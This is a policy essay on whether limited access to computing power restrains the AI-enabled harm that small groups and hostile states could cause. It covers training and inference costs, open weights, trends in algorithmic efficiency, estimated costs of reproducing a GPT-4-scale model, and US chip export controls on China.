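# Whether access to compute limits how much harm a small or hostile actor could do with advanced AI

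## What the question means and how the argument runs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and the amount needed for the most advanced models is very expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million. Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), a podcast interview with a researcher who studies how governments could control compute, discusses this figure. Heim guessed that it covered the whole development effort and that the final training run took less than half of it. Hardly any private person, gang or terrorist cell has that much money, and a government can at least try to stop a rival state from buying the best chips.

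Some researchers and officials argue that if dangerous AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and governments can control who gets that compute, then the people most likely to misuse AI will not be able to use it to do the most serious harm. Others object that finished models spread, that using a model takes far less compute than making one, and that plenty of harm can be done without a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date). The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "compute limits harm" can mean several different things.

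### Training a model and using one

An AI chip works by doing arithmetic. One operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how much compute went into a model. FLOPS means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Heim complains in the interview that newspapers confuse the two. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a one followed by 26 zeros. When Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they knew of no public model that had crossed that threshold.

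A developer creates a model by training it, which means running an enormous body of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the network's predictions. Compute is one of three technical ingredients, along with data and algorithms (the methods and the code), and skilled people have to combine them. Policy people single out compute partly because performance rises with it fairly predictably, and partly because a chip is a physical object in one place, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short companion to the longer study by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that the training compute of notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

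Using the finished model is called inference. A user sends a question, the model computes an answer, and the bill depends on the number of tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of a word long. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of the training run. But popular services have many users, so most AI compute already goes to inference, according to Sastry and colleagues. Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90 per cent of its own workload.

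Whether inference is cheap depends on how much of it someone wants. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, gave the price of one OpenAI model of the time as $0.002 for 750 words, which works out at $2,000 for a million messages of that length. A fraudster can afford that, but a government that wants a model to monitor a whole population's messages around the clock needs data centres.

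### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In 2023 Heim estimated that the leading models were half a terabyte to a terabyte in size, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A single AI chip had 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding such a model in memory to run it takes roughly seven to thirteen of the larger chips. That is expensive for a private person but easily affordable for a company. By Heim's numbers, training a frontier model took more than a thousand chips for a couple of months. It matters a great deal who has the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

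The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own chips, so outsiders can only send it requests. The developer can filter those requests, check who its customers are and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, so the developer loses these controls, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have them. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. This typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips.

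Theft blurs the distinction between open and closed models, since a thief who copies a closed model's weights can do anything with them that he could do with an open model's. Customers of a closed model also don't need their own chips, which matters later in the argument. Someone with a laptop and a credit card can use a model that fills a rack of machines in another country.

### Actors and harms

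Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. In their "Misuse Chain", somebody acquires the means and uses them, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. Compute affects only part of the first step, because most attacks also need things unrelated to AI. For example, a toxin design hurts nobody until someone obtains the ingredients and makes the toxin.

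In this debate, small actors are individuals and groups without the resources of a state or a large company. A shortage of compute affects them quite differently. A lone individual has savings, consumer hardware and perhaps a subscription to an AI service. A criminal group has more money and can treat compute as a business expense that its next fraud will recover. A terrorist group cannot count on such income, but it may aim at far worse harm than a criminal would find profitable. Both kinds of group have to stay hidden, which makes a large order of chips awkward even when they can afford it.

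A hostile state here means a government that would use AI against others and that another government tries to deny advanced chips. Unlike a small actor, it already has money, engineers and data centres, though it may lack large numbers of the newest chips. People who say compute limits a small actor are picturing someone who has almost none, while those who say it limits a state are picturing a rival that has plenty and still falls behind. Evidence about one case is of little use in judging the other, but people debating the question easily shift between them.

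The harms also spread over a wide range:

- Fraud and harassment include deceptive emails tailored to their victims and fake sexual images of real people. Each case is small next to a catastrophe, but there are many of them, and the models involved can be modest.
- Cyberattacks run from petty intrusions to the disabling of essential services. The attacker looks for flaws in software, and the defender can use the same kind of AI to find the flaws first and repair them.
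- A mass-casualty attack, for instance with a biological weapon, needs to succeed only once. The contribution of AI might be a modest amount of expert advice, which takes few tokens, and the physical work remains.
- Some harms grow with scale. Mass surveillance is the clearest example: a government runs face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing over millions of people without a break. Anderljung and Hazell cite China's use of such systems in the persecution of the Uyghurs. Here the amount of computing is close to being the harm itself.

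Large propaganda campaigns fall between the first group and the last. Fraud campaigns do too if they grow large enough, which is a problem for the argument.

### Four things that "limit" can mean

On the strongest reading, an actor without a great deal of compute will never be able to do a given kind of harm. This reading is also the easiest to refute, because the price of any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Hardware does more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown call the combined result rising compute efficiency, meaning more model performance for the same spending on training. Heim and Pilz give an example in a shorter piece, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training a program to classify images with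 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As compute efficiency rises, more actors can train a model of a given performance, which they call the access effect. Lack of compute could keep a fixed capability permanently out of an actor's reach only if this process stopped.

The need for compute may therefore delay small actors. In the 2023 interview, Wiblin asked Heim when somebody with $100,000 could train their own GPT-4. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, or about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every year, and that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years. Together these halve the cost one and a half times a year, so ten halvings would take a little under seven years. Heim said seven to eight years, but cautioned that the estimate might be unreliable because the rate for algorithms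 came from image recognition and might not carry over to language models, and because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Wiblin thought that it would happen within fifteen years in any case, and maybe within ten.

That sum is the waiting time for someone who trains a model from scratch. Someone who can download an equally good model waits only until somebody releases one, which may be much sooner. Heim and Pilz describe a critical period between when a large developer discovers a dangerous capability and when many others can reproduce it. Even a short delay is worth having if governments use that period to build defences, but the harm only arrives later if nobody prepares.

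Compute could also limit how often or how widely an actor can do harm. A group with the weights of a strong model and ten chips can run only a few copies at a time and produce a limited number of tokens a day. How much this matters depends on the harm. A surveillance state would be severely limited, since with half the compute it could watch only about half as many people, or the same number with a worse model. The limit would hardly affect someone who needs answers to a few hard questions.

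On the remaining reading, limited compute leaves an actor at a disadvantage against defenders. As compute efficiency rises, every actor, rich or poor, gets more performance for the same spending, which Heim and Pilz call the performance effect. In their illustration, a large developer reaches a dangerous capability first and has something more powerful by the time a smaller company reaches the same capability. Police forces, software companies and governments might then use the better model to defend against people who have the weaker one, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before those people can exploit them.

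Heim and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute capabilities, which seems to be the right way to ask whether a lead in AI protects a defender. In a contest, such as attack and defence on a computer network, a small lead may be enough. But if an attacker needs only a certain level of skill to cause a catastrophe, the defender's lead may help very little. Heim and Pilz name biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has superior models.

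### The argument in five premises

The full argument, in a form strong enough to test, goes like this:

1. The gravest harms need capabilities that only very large training runs produce.
2. Governments and companies can keep small and hostile actors from getting that much compute.
3. These actors cannot get such a model in another way.
4. Using such a model for grave harm also takes more compute than they can get.
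5. The systems within their reach cannot do comparable harm.

If all of this is true, small and hostile actors cannot do the most serious harm with AI, in large part because they lack compute.

Premise 1 ties compute to danger. The steady relation between training compute and performance supports this premise, but general performance is not the same as the ability to do one particular bad thing. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outdid human experts with fewer than 10^23 operations, which Heim and colleagues put at about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. They concede that compute may be the wrong tool for governing small specialised models with dangerous capabilities, because any rule strict enough to cover them would also cover harmless models of the same size.

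Chip controls are meant to make premise 2 true. The premise depends on chips being physical objects and on only a small number of firms making the best ones.

Premise 3 covers every route to a capable model other than training one from scratch. An actor might download open weights, steal closed ones, or pay for access to a closed model through its developer's service. Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers and gets much of the larger model's ability for far less compute.

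Premise 4 has become more interesting as developers have found that a model does better when it spends more compute on each answer, for instance by reasoning at length or by producing many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, argues that if getting the best out of a model takes a lot of inference compute, then open-weight models and the theft of closed ones matter somewhat less, because a person without chips cannot do much with the weights. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that extra inference can also change how risky a model is without any additional training compute, which counts against premise 1.

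The argument needs Premise 5 because, even if the gravest harms require a frontier model and the actor cannot have one, the actor may do something else of similar weight. Ten thousand frauds might add up to a disaster. A small specialised model might do what nobody thought possible below a certain size. The systems such an actor can get also improve every year. Premise 5 is meant to rule out these substitutes, and its plausibility depends heavily on what counts as "comparable" harm. Someone who counts only deaths on a large scale will find the premise much easier to accept than someone who adds up money lost and lives ruined.

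The argument needs premises 1, 2 and 5, and at least one of 3 and 4. To do grave harm with a powerful model, an actor has to get hold of the model and run it enough. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, so that premise 3 is false in his case. If his attack would occupy ten thousand chips for a month, he still cannot carry it out, and the argument holds because of premise 4. Now suppose that running the model takes little compute, so that premise 4 is false. The argument then depends on premise 3, that the weights stay where they are. If both premises are false, the attacker has the model and the means to use it, and the $100 million that somebody else spent on training does not stop him.

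Premise 2 has no such backup, because an actor who can gather enough compute for a frontier training run can train the model himself instead of stealing or downloading one, provided he has the data and the skilled people. He will almost certainly have enough chips to run the model too, so premise 4 also fails.

Even the mutual support between premises 3 and 4 is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, premise 4 may be true of mass surveillance but false of advice to a would-be poisoner. If so, once the weights are out of the developer's control, the argument still holds for surveillance but fails for poisoning. Second, a customer who gets past the checks on a developer's paid service can use both the model and the chips. Premise 3 then fails because he has access to the model, and premise 4 fails, or becomes a question of what he can pay, because the developer's data centre does the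 computing. The obstacle is then the company's screening of its customers and their requests, which may work well or badly regardless of any shortage of compute.

These limits also depend on the date. A ceiling requires the premises to hold permanently, while a delay requires them to hold only for a time. If the weights have leaked but chips are still scarce, a cap on quantity remains. The disadvantage against defenders can persist even after all five premises have failed, because it requires only that somebody better equipped has a better model than the attacker, even if the attacker's model is dangerous.

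### Who holds the argument and who disputes it

The argument's best-known supporters defend a weaker version of it. Heim said in 2023 that controlling compute means controlling the most capable systems "to some degree", that it gains some years, and that it always needs to be combined with other measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which he wrote with Leonie Koessler, takes the same position on rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, describing such thresholds as useful but not sufficient on their own.

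Sastry and eighteen co-authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI write that compute is a particularly effective point of intervention compared with data and algorithms. They add that small-scale uses of compute could also pose major risks and probably need other remedies. Individual co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in the paper.

US officials have defended their chip controls mainly by pointing to hostile states. The controls of October 2022 cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Heim summarises Washington's reasons as China's ambition to lead the world in AI, its use of AI in human rights abuses, and military uses. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) quotes a later government document that refers to threats from "both AI training and inference at scale". This reasoning applies premises 2 and 4 to a state. It has little to do with a lone fraudster,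 and the controls exempt consumer devices such as gaming chips.

The critics dispute different premises. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questions the link between compute and danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asks whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at a particular amount of compute. She concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

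Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research institute, disputes premise 5. He argues that small models are already dangerous and that protections built around large amounts of compute leave serious gaps. He bases this partly on simulations in which most of the fraud and disinformation campaigns he studied could run on consumer-grade hardware. None of the simulated campaigns is a mass-casualty attack, so someone could accept his claims about fraud, fake voices and disinformation and still believe that limited access to compute prevents small groups from causing a catastrophe.

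## Whether dangerous capabilities require the largest training runs

Premise 1 claims that models become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, and that only the models trained with the most compute have the capabilities behind the gravest harms. Good evidence links compute to general capability. The second claim is mostly an inference from that evidence, and even if it is right, it holds only for a time, because the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling.

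### What more compute buys

AI researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark hard enough to test a strong model is too hard for a weak one, so no single benchmark can rank models across many years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Most of the team work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scores 2.65.

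They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family the methods and data stayed the same while the amount of training compute varied. Ho and colleagues described the relationship with a short equation:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The number k determines how much capability rises for a given increase in compute, and it averaged 0.168 across the three families. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Covering the whole distance by increasing compute alone would take roughly 500 times as much.

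The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year without any extra compute (the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5). GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that scores only 2.09. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its findings, OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which means training it further after it has learned from its main body of text, for instance to make it reason at length before it answers.

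So premise 1 is false if "the largest training runs" is taken literally. It still holds in a looser sense, because the developers who can afford enormous runs make the most capable models. In September 2026 the top three models on Epoch's index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same scale, were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A general score is still a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. GPT-6 Astra leads the index overall and in mathematics, but Epoch AI scores it 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Software engineering is probably the closest of these to what a cyberattack requires, though the score doesn't measure the ability to carry one out. If a developer can push a model ahead in one skill, someone who wants only that skill may need less compute than the overall ranking suggests.

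Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. They distinguish a model's performance, a measured quantity such as its accuracy in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, the things people can do with it. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance crosses some threshold. GPT-4, the first model they know of trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed skills in mathematics and coding that nobody had seen in earlier models. They expect harmful capabilities to follow the same pattern, because most of these probably also need high performance.

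That is a reasonable prediction, but it leaves open whether useful help with hacking or virology begins at 10^25 FLOP or at a hundredth of that. Pilz and colleagues also point out that developers may overlook a dangerous capability until the model is already in wide use, so the developer that first reaches a capability may not be the first to discover it.

The premise that dangerous capabilities require the largest training runs is weakest in biology, where a single successful attack could kill the most people. The original AlphaFold, a predecessor of the protein program AlphaFold 2, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, its language model of the same year. Renting enough compute for 10^20 FLOP now costs a few hundred dollars. A specialised model that predicts how viruses interact with their hosts could help a weapon-maker and might need just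 as little compute.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues break the falling cost of training into two steps. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, turns an investment of i dollars into a budget of b operations. Algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, turns those operations into a performance p. Putting the steps together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

and the combined function is compute efficiency. GPT-3, for example, cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

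To see who benefits, they imagine three actors with fixed budgets: a large developer, a smaller company and an individual. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that compute efficiency rises tenfold a year and that the large developer first reaches some capability X by spending $100 million. The company, with $1 million, reaches X two years later, and the individual, with $10,000, reaches it after four. This is the access effect. The performance effect is that, after those four years, the large developer's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

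If an actor's budget is R times smaller than the pioneer's and compute efficiency multiplies by g each year, the actor waits log R / log g years. Widening the budget gap from 100-fold to 10,000-fold only doubles the wait, so a big advantage in money gives the pioneer a fairly modest lead in time.

The model assumes that nobody raises their spending, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the gap between rich and poor developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold annually and the compute used in them fivefold. Leading developers also keep their best methods to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. The third assumption overstates the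 gap, because people can download a model that somebody else paid to train.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so richer developers have had nothing to gain on that task for twenty years. When the leading developers reach such a ceiling, everyone else catches up. This is good for competition in a market, but dangerous when the task is building a weapon. If models' advice on a dangerous task becomes good enough, further progress gives the leading companies no advantage in that task, while the number of people who can train an adequate model keeps growing.

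Even a small lead is valuable in a contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of traders who profit from being slightly faster than others. They also describe winner-takes-all effects, where an early leader keeps its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance because its model is built into software that people already use. Those effects protect a company's market share but do not make the public safer, because someone who wants to cause harm does not need customers.

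### How fast the compute requirement falls

For years the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from its main body of text. After a data update, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open-weight models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

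Ho's later work with Denain gives a higher estimate. Holding k fixed at 0.168, the team found that b, the quality of methods and data, rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold, each year. But the estimate depends heavily on k. Values of k from the first two LLaMA families give fivefold and fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

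*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a still higher estimate. For each level of capability, it fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line, and about sixtyfold in an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

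These estimates partly measure different things. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. MIRI asks how cheaply a follower can reach a level already reached by others, which is the right question about small actors because they are followers almost by definition. However, a follower's savings may come from distillation, which still depends on somebody else's expensive run. Ho and Denain's team removed distilled models from their data.

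The data are also thin. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives an improvement of five to the twelfth power per year, or more than 200 million-fold. Ho also concedes that his 2024 paper wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. According to another researcher, Parker Whitfill, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower because of this error. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, so some of the measured progress may not carry over to real tasks. Ho's best guess is a tenfold improvement per year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

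### Whether small developers share in the gains

All these estimates assume that an improvement in methods is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew as the runs got bigger.

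They then tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold. Extrapolated to the typical large runs of 2023, their results give 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data make up 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rich developers have gained much more from new methods than poor ones have. They suggest that at 10^16 FLOP methods may have improved only twentyfold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware in a decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had concluded in an appendix, from a statistical fit to published results, that this kind of scale dependence was negligible.

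*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a toy model of each view. In the conventional one, capability C equals A times T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A doubles every developer's capability. In the extreme alternative, C equals T times the smaller of A and T. If A rises from 10 to 100 in this second model, a developer with a T of 100 becomes ten times as capable, while one with a T of 10 gains nothing.

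If the alternative is even roughly right, small actors will wait longer than the headline rates suggest. Another reason to expect a longer wait is that an annual rate measured against LSTMs includes the one-off gain from switching to transformers. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so nobody trying to reproduce it can get that gain again.

But the experiments used very little compute. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry standard in 2023, performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds at 40 per cent of its top speed, and could complete the largest of Gundlach's runs in less than an hour. Even a hobbyist can use far more compute than that. The range that matters for a criminal group or a small company, perhaps 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, is well above anything in the experiments. Epoch AI's newsletter calls the extrapolation heroic.

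Better data may also help small developers more than better model designs do. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained models with the public methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed twelvefold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Anyone can download the data collections, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection is especially valuable for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor data. Combined progress was still only 1.57-fold a year, well below all the central estimates above.

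The past bias towards large runs may not be permanent either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to huge runs because their employers were doing huge runs. Developers with little compute would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues are less hopeful for these developers, because a method that helps only at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, and a developer who cannot run large tests may never find it. This would further handicap a state that has lost access to the best chips.

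### What it costs to catch up with 2023

Suppose a capability took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, roughly the scale of GPT-4, and somebody wants to reproduce it from scratch in 2026. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, an H100 completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour.

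| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in 2026 (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^25 | 13.9 million | $28 million | $63 million |
| 3x (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 7.4 × 10^23 | 510,000 | $1 million | $2.3 million |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues) | 9.3 × 10^22 | 64,000 | $130,000 | $290,000 |
| 16x (MIRI, median) | 4.9 × 10^21 | 3,400 | $6,800 | $15,000 |
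| 60x (MIRI, weighted average) | 9.3 × 10^19 | 64 | $130 | $290 |

At sixfold a year, the job takes 64 chips for six weeks, and at threefold it takes about 500. Sixtyfold a year may describe a burst of progress among particular models, but the bottom row compounds it for three years, and the result is very hard to believe. The run would be only nine times the size of the largest in Patel and Han's experiments, and they had to evaluate those models on relatively easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

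Two dollars an hour was a fair price for renting an H100 at the start of 2026, but it is now low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with short-term capacity sold out. By August the rent was approaching $3, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Rents for Nvidia's newer B200 also rose, by 120 per cent between January and the autumn, according to an investment firm's figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026).

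Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, but that is the gain for companies that buy chips by the thousand. Someone who rents a few dozen has lately been paying more for the same chip, so for them the access effect has come entirely from better methods.

Even the $290,000 version buys only one successful training run. Training a large model is difficult engineering, and the people who can do it earn high salaries elsewhere. Runs fail, and developers do many smaller ones before the big one. Most R&D compute spending goes to work other than the final run (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). A follower can skip some, but not all, of the earlier experiments by copying published work.

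Good data may cost more than the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, according to Epoch AI, including on practice environments for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and whatever succeeded is strengthened. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from it, but public figures on how much compute it takes are too poor to estimate a trend, so the table leaves out that compute too. All these omissions mean the true cost is higher than the table shows, perhaps several times higher at the bottom, where salaries alone would far exceed the cost of renting chips.

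### How long the wait is

Heim estimated in 2023 that the cost of a GPT-4 would fall a thousandfold in seven to eight years, but the newer figures shorten this. If hardware improves by 49 per cent a year, the fall takes about four and a half years with methods improving threefold a year, and a little over three with methods improving sixfold. If rents stop falling and only the methods improve, it takes about four to six years. With Patel and Han's 1.57-fold yearly improvement in methods, it would take eight years even with cheaper hardware, and with MIRI's 20-fold it would take two.

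So premise 1 supports a delay but not a permanent ceiling. The delay is a few years for someone with a thousandth of the pioneer's budget. For a hostile state with a tenth of the leaders' compute, the same formula gives one to two years, depending on whether the threefold or sixfold rate is used. The premise does not bear on how much harm an actor could do, which depends on inference compute.

The case for a lasting disadvantage is stronger than the case for a long delay. An actor on a fixed budget benefits only from rising efficiency, while frontier developers also benefit from their own rising spending. At the threefold and sixfold rates, such an actor advances as far in a year as the frontier did in about seven or eight months, so it falls another four or five months behind every year, even as it gains capabilities that were once out of reach. If the improvements help large runs more,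 as Gundlach and colleagues believe, it falls behind faster.

Even if the gap between leading AI developers and small actors keeps growing, it protects defenders only when the outcome depends on relative capability. Someone who needs a fixed level of AI help with a biological weapon can wait until that help becomes affordable.

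## Whether chips can be kept from small and hostile actors

Estimates of how long a poorer actor has to wait assume that anyone with the money can get chips. Premise 2 is that governments and companies can prevent this, at least for the quantities that a frontier training run takes. The premise is true for small actors, but mainly because they couldn't afford that many chips anyway. The one large test for states has been the United States' restrictions on sales of AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. China now has far fewer AI chips than the United States, though probably enough for some very large training runs.

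### Four properties and two customers

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. How much these properties help depends on the customer. One customer might be a group that rents 64 H100s for six weeks, which would be enough to reproduce a model on the scale of GPT-4 if methods improve sixfold a year. Another might be a state that builds a data centre with 100,000 of the same chips.

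How easily chips can be detected depends mostly on how many there are. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the state's chips need about 128 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Such a building can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a large power supply. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suggests that China could still hide one by disguising its power consumption at an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a hydroelectric dam. The United States might then learn of a major advance one to two years late. The renting group's chips draw about 82 kilowatts in somebody else's building, among thousands of others, so an outside observer cannot pick them out. Even after finding a data centre, an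 observer cannot tell from the outside what the chips are computing, or for whom.

Compute is excludable because a user must either own chips or rent them, and whoever has the chips can disconnect everyone else. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A cloud company can cut off a small group that rents chips, but it needs a reason to suspect the group first. A hostile state that buys chips can be excluded only until delivery. Once the chips are in its own data centre, no foreign government can switch them off by ordinary means.

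Chips are quantifiable, meaning that people can count them and look up how fast they are. A cloud company knows exactly how many chip-hours a customer has bought, but an order for 64 chips is unremarkable. Outsiders who want to count a state's chips have to rely on sales records and inspections, and smugglers have an interest in undermining both. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached the copies to other equipment.

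The concentrated supply chain is the property that hurts a state most. Nvidia has over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for making the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government with influence over these three firms can cut a state off from most of the world's supply. The state cannot quickly replace all of it, but it can replace some. In 2022 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made 7-nanometre-generation chips on older machines by building up each pattern in several passes, which CSIS calls well beyond what experts had thought possible. None of this affects a group that rents chips, which needs only one company willing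 to rent to it.

All four properties therefore work much better against the state than against the group. Sastry and colleagues accept this and advise governments to leave small-scale compute alone, since monitoring it would threaten privacy. US policy has taken the same approach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes a January 2024 US proposal that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report only those training large models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. President Trump has since revoked the order behind the proposal.

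The price of a frontier training run keeps small actors from attempting one. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, or $139 million at $2 an hour, not counting salaries, data and failed attempts. At that price, chip controls make little difference to small actors. Some can afford smaller runs, which nobody is trying to prevent.

### How many chips China has

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese figure consists of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules and 1.9 million from the Chinese company Huawei over 2024 and 2025. The Huawei figure looks too high. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's 2024 production at 200,000 chips and its reported target at 400,000. To reach 1.9 million, Huawei would have had to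 make 1.7 million in 2025 alone.

A simple count also doesn't reflect differences in speed between chips, so researchers often convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top speed by that of an H100. Measured by computing power, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling.

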